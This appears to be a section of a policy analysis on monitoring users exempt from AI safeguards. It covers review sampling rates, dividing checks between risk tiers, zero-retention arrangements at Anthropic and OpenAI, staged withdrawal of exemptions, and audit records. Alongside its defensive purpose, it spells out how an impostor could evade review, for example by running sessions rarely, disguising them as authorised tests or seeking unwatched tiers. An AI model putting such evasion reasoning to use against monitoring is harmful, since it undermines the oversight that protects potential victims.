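Suppose exempt users run a million sessions a year, and reviewers read 3,000 of them at random without finding any harm. If 0.1% of all sessions were harmful, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of that size. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, but there could still be up to about 1,000 harmful sessions a year. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 30,000 reviews with no harm found. These figures assume reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise 80%, the limit after 3,000 reviews is about 1,250 harmful sessions.

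Catching a particular impostor is a different problem, since he gives reviewers a new chance each time he misuses his access. Suppose they read 5% of sessions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones. Each harmful session then has a 4% chance of exposing him, and the chance that at least one of *n* sessions does so is

> 1 − 0.96ⁿ

An attacker who runs 40 harmful sessions has about an 80% chance of being caught. If he continues until reviewers catch him, he runs 25 sessions on average. An attacker who needs only one session has a 96% chance of escaping.

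The calculation assumes that the operator selects each session independently, that every harmful session gives reviewers a fresh chance to recognise it, and that they act at once. If reviewers are a week behind, an impostor who runs five harmful sessions a day completes another 35 after the one that exposes him. The second assumption is the least realistic, because a skilled impostor may make all his sessions look like authorised tests. If reviewers would always recognise 80% of impostors and never recognise the rest, their chance of catching one with 40 harmful sessions falls to about 70%, and it could not exceed 80% however many sessions he ran.

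The 80% recognition rate may be too high, because people tend to overlook targets that they rarely see. In a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening, the error rate was 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when fewer than 1% did. An operator can measure the recognition rate and give reviewers practice by planting invented harmful sessions among the real ones.

Reviewing 5% of a million sessions means reading 50,000. At ten minutes each, that is about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. An AI agent's session can run for hours and would take much longer to read, so most operators will have to choose which users to review most closely.

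### Dividing reviews between tiers

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that reviewing people in proportion to their risk can be no better than choosing them at random. In its model, exactly one person in a population is an offender, and the authority knows each person's probability *p* of being that offender. The authority checks one person at a time, choosing each with probability *q*, until it finds the offender. It keeps no record of whom it has already checked.

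If the offender is someone whom each check selects with probability *q*, finding him takes 1/*q* checks on average. Since anyone might be the offender, the expected number of checks is the sum of *p*/*q* over the whole population. The values of *q* must add up to 1, so more attention to one person means less for others. Raising *q* slightly for one person lowers the sum at a rate of *p*/*q*². As long as this rate is higher for one person than for another, moving some checks to the first person improves the total. At the best division the rate is the same for everyone, which means that

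> q is proportional to √p

If the members of one group are each 100 times as risky as the members of another, they should get ten times as many checks per person.

Suppose a lower tier has 10,000 accounts and an upper tier has 100, and each upper-tier account is 100 times as likely as a lower-tier account to belong to the offender. The offender is then equally likely to be in either tier.

| How the operator divides its checks | Share going to the upper tier | Average checks needed to find the offender |
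|---|---|---|
| Equally per head | 1% | 10,100 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 10,100 |
| By the square root of risk | 9% | 6,050 |

Checking accounts in proportion to risk finds an offender in the upper tier quickly, but half of all checks go to the same 100 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. Finding an offender in the lower tier takes 20,000 checks on average.

The rule changes if reviewers sometimes fail to recognise the offender. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, show that checks should be proportional to the square root of *p*/*s*, where *s* is the chance of recognition. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of harm in the lower tier but only 20% in the upper tier, where honest users also simulate attacks. Each upper-tier account should then get 20 times as many checks as a lower-tier account, instead of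 ten times as many.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport gets only one chance to catch a terrorist, so it should minimise the probability that he gets through rather than the average number of checks needed to find him. In Meng's example, an airport knows the risk of each of 880 passengers and can check 220. Choosing at random misses the terrorist 75% of the time, the square-root rule misses him 34% of the time, and checking the 220 riskiest passengers misses him 15% of the time.

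Press's rule is appropriate when an impostor needs the model's help over many sessions. When a single answer could do enormous damage, Meng's reasoning applies, and the operator should concentrate on the riskiest users and check their requests before the model answers.

However, Meng's best strategy for a single chance leaves 660 passengers unchecked, and an operator should never leave exempt users unchecked. In Press's formula, the expected number of checks becomes infinite if anyone who could be the offender has a *q* of zero. Neither model allows for attackers choosing where to go. They would look for the unwatched tier, as the terrorists in *Carnival Booth* looked for members whom the airport never searched. Both models also assume that the operator already knows the risks. In practice it learns them partly from reviews, so a tier that nobody reviews will have no recorded misuse and will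 continue to look safe.

### Confidential work and stored logs

Many users who most need an exemption also have the best reasons to keep their work private. A penetration tester's sessions may describe an unpatched flaw in a client's payment system, and anyone who stole the logs could exploit the flaw.

Some business customers used to have zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed each prompt and response and then discarded them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models like them. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

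Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why regulated companies found this hard to accept. They would have to tell all their customers that another company held the data, and change their contracts. Laws and professional rules also limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so the companies wanted their own staff to review anything the system flagged.

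Anthropic changed its data retention rule in September, less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity and sends any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the content. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal applications with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that real-time classifiers still apply to these customers and that the company may withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

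The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, but an organisation that already has a retention exception for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal security work. The terms therefore let a customer combine zero retention with Red Team Access, under which the safeguards blocked nothing in Anthropic's own test. Without stored logs, Anthropic can't compare sessions over time, review a random sample, or examine past sessions after a theft. Preventing misuse then depends almost entirely on the original vetting and the customer's own security.

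OpenAI announced a similar compromise in August. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's software looks for patterns across a customer's sessions and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal. OpenAI can therefore act against an account without seeing the evidence, though it may struggle to tell a hired tester from a criminal.

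Sending alerts to the customer works well against takeover, because a firm whose key has been stolen wants to stop the thief. It also works against many insiders, since an employer knows which tests it ordered. But an impostor who registered a fake security firm would receive the alerts about himself, and a captured organisation would investigate its own misconduct. Even honest customers may not keep up with the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now assign staff to review them, and Cloudflare, with far more resources than most, fell behind on its certificate alerts.

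An operator could require an answer within a day to every serious alert about an exempt user. Like OpenAI, it could also receive the alert's category and severity directly. It could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry, which would reveal any later changes by the customer but not the entry's content.

Thirty days of logs can also be too few. If a company discovers a theft after six weeks, the logs of the thief's first 12 days are gone, except for anything the software flagged. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators but would expose honest users to more damage from a leak. A reasonable compromise is to keep content for 30 days and keep times, devices and classifier scores for longer.

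OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. It promises written notice in advance, which is fair to innocent customers but also means that someone misusing the service has time to stop.

### Withdrawing an exemption in steps

An operator that revokes an exemption after one alert will punish many innocent users, but waiting for proof may let the misuse continue for weeks. The operator can avoid both problems by starting with measures that are quick and easy to reverse. The table gives a suggested order for the measures.

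| Step | What the operator does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Restores the ordinary checks on the kind of request that caused the alert | At once, even on weak evidence |
| Suspend | Stops all exempt use by the account and cancels its keys and open sessions | Within minutes, if the evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe |
| Investigate | Contacts the holder through details it already had, and checks who authorised the work | Within days |
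| Revoke | Ends the exemption permanently, or gives an innocent holder a new credential | When the investigation ends |
| Review past activity | Examines everything since the holder was last certainly in control, and any linked accounts | Finishes after revocation, but saves the logs at suspension, before they expire |
| Notify | Gives the holder reasons, and warns victims, any impersonated firm and the issuer of any false evidence | As soon as a warning wouldn't help the attacker |
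| Hear an appeal | Has someone who took no part in the decision review it | Within a published time limit |

The operator's response should depend on how the exemption was exploited. If an attacker took over an honest holder's account, she needs a new credential and help securing the account. An impostor should lose his exemption permanently, and the operator should recheck anyone who applied with the same documents. If one employee misused a firm's access, the operator can remove that person and let the firm's other testers keep their access, provided the firm cooperated.

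Capture is harder to prove, since each request may be defensible. It helps if exemptions expire by default, for example after a year, because the operator can then ask again who owns and funds the organisation before renewing, and can decline to renew without proving misconduct.

Expiry also limits how long a patient impostor can use an exemption before he has to pass vetting again. At the same 4% chance of detection per session, someone who runs one harmful session a month has only a 39% chance of being caught in a year. The published rules of Anthropic's program mention neither an expiry date for approvals nor an appeal against withdrawal.

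### Wrong alerts and large customers

Most first alerts will be wrong, because so few sessions are harmful. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful and reviewers read 5% at random, which would include about five harmful ones. If they recognise four of those and wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate sessions they read, they raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

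A second reviewer can remove most of these errors. If this reviewer also recognises 80% of the harmful sessions and clears 95% of the false alarms, about three correct flags and 25 wrong ones remain. By the earlier rule for blocking, suspending all the accounts still flagged is worthwhile if continued misuse would do more than about eight times the damage of a wrong suspension. That is probably true of attacks on a power grid, but not of a tester who may have scanned a server she wasn't authorised to scan. The operator should restore the ordinary checks on her scanning and ask her what happened. If she was innocent, it should also clear the flag from her record so it doesn't count against her later.

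An operator may be less willing to act against a customer that brings in a lot of money. Anthropic's talks about retention included a quarter of the 100 largest US companies by revenue and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. These customers had good reasons to object, and the change doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own judgement. But customers with that much influence over a monitoring rule could also resist a suspension.

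Browser makers had to remove their largest certificate issuers in stages to keep websites working. An AI developer usually has an easier task, because a holder that loses its exemption can still use the ordinary model. The developer can also suspend one user or workspace instead of a whole organization such as a bank. It should decide in advance what evidence leads to suspension, and have staff with no responsibility for sales decide when to suspend.

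### Records for an auditor

An outside auditor can find out whether an operator follows its own rules, but only if the operator has kept the right records.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every exemption, with its holder, scope, evidence, approver and expiry date | Whether exemptions have piled up on one account or outlasted their purpose |
| Every change to that list | Whether an employee exempted someone without a second person's approval |
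| How the operator chose sessions for review, with results for each tier and for planted tests | Whether any tier went unwatched, and how much harm reviewers miss |
| Alerts, including those sent to customers, with times and outcomes | How long misuse continued, and which customers never answered |
| Exceptions to data retention, with reasons | Which holders have both lighter blocking and no stored logs |
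| Each time staff opened a private session | Whether they had a good reason |
| Withdrawals and appeals, with evidence and dates | How often the operator was wrong, and whether large customers got more time than small ones |

The auditor should choose which accounts to examine, because an operator could pick the ones with the best records. For each account, she can ask the issuer of the original evidence whether that evidence is still valid. She should also try a few test credentials that the operator has revoked, since the servers may still accept credentials that are listed as revoked.
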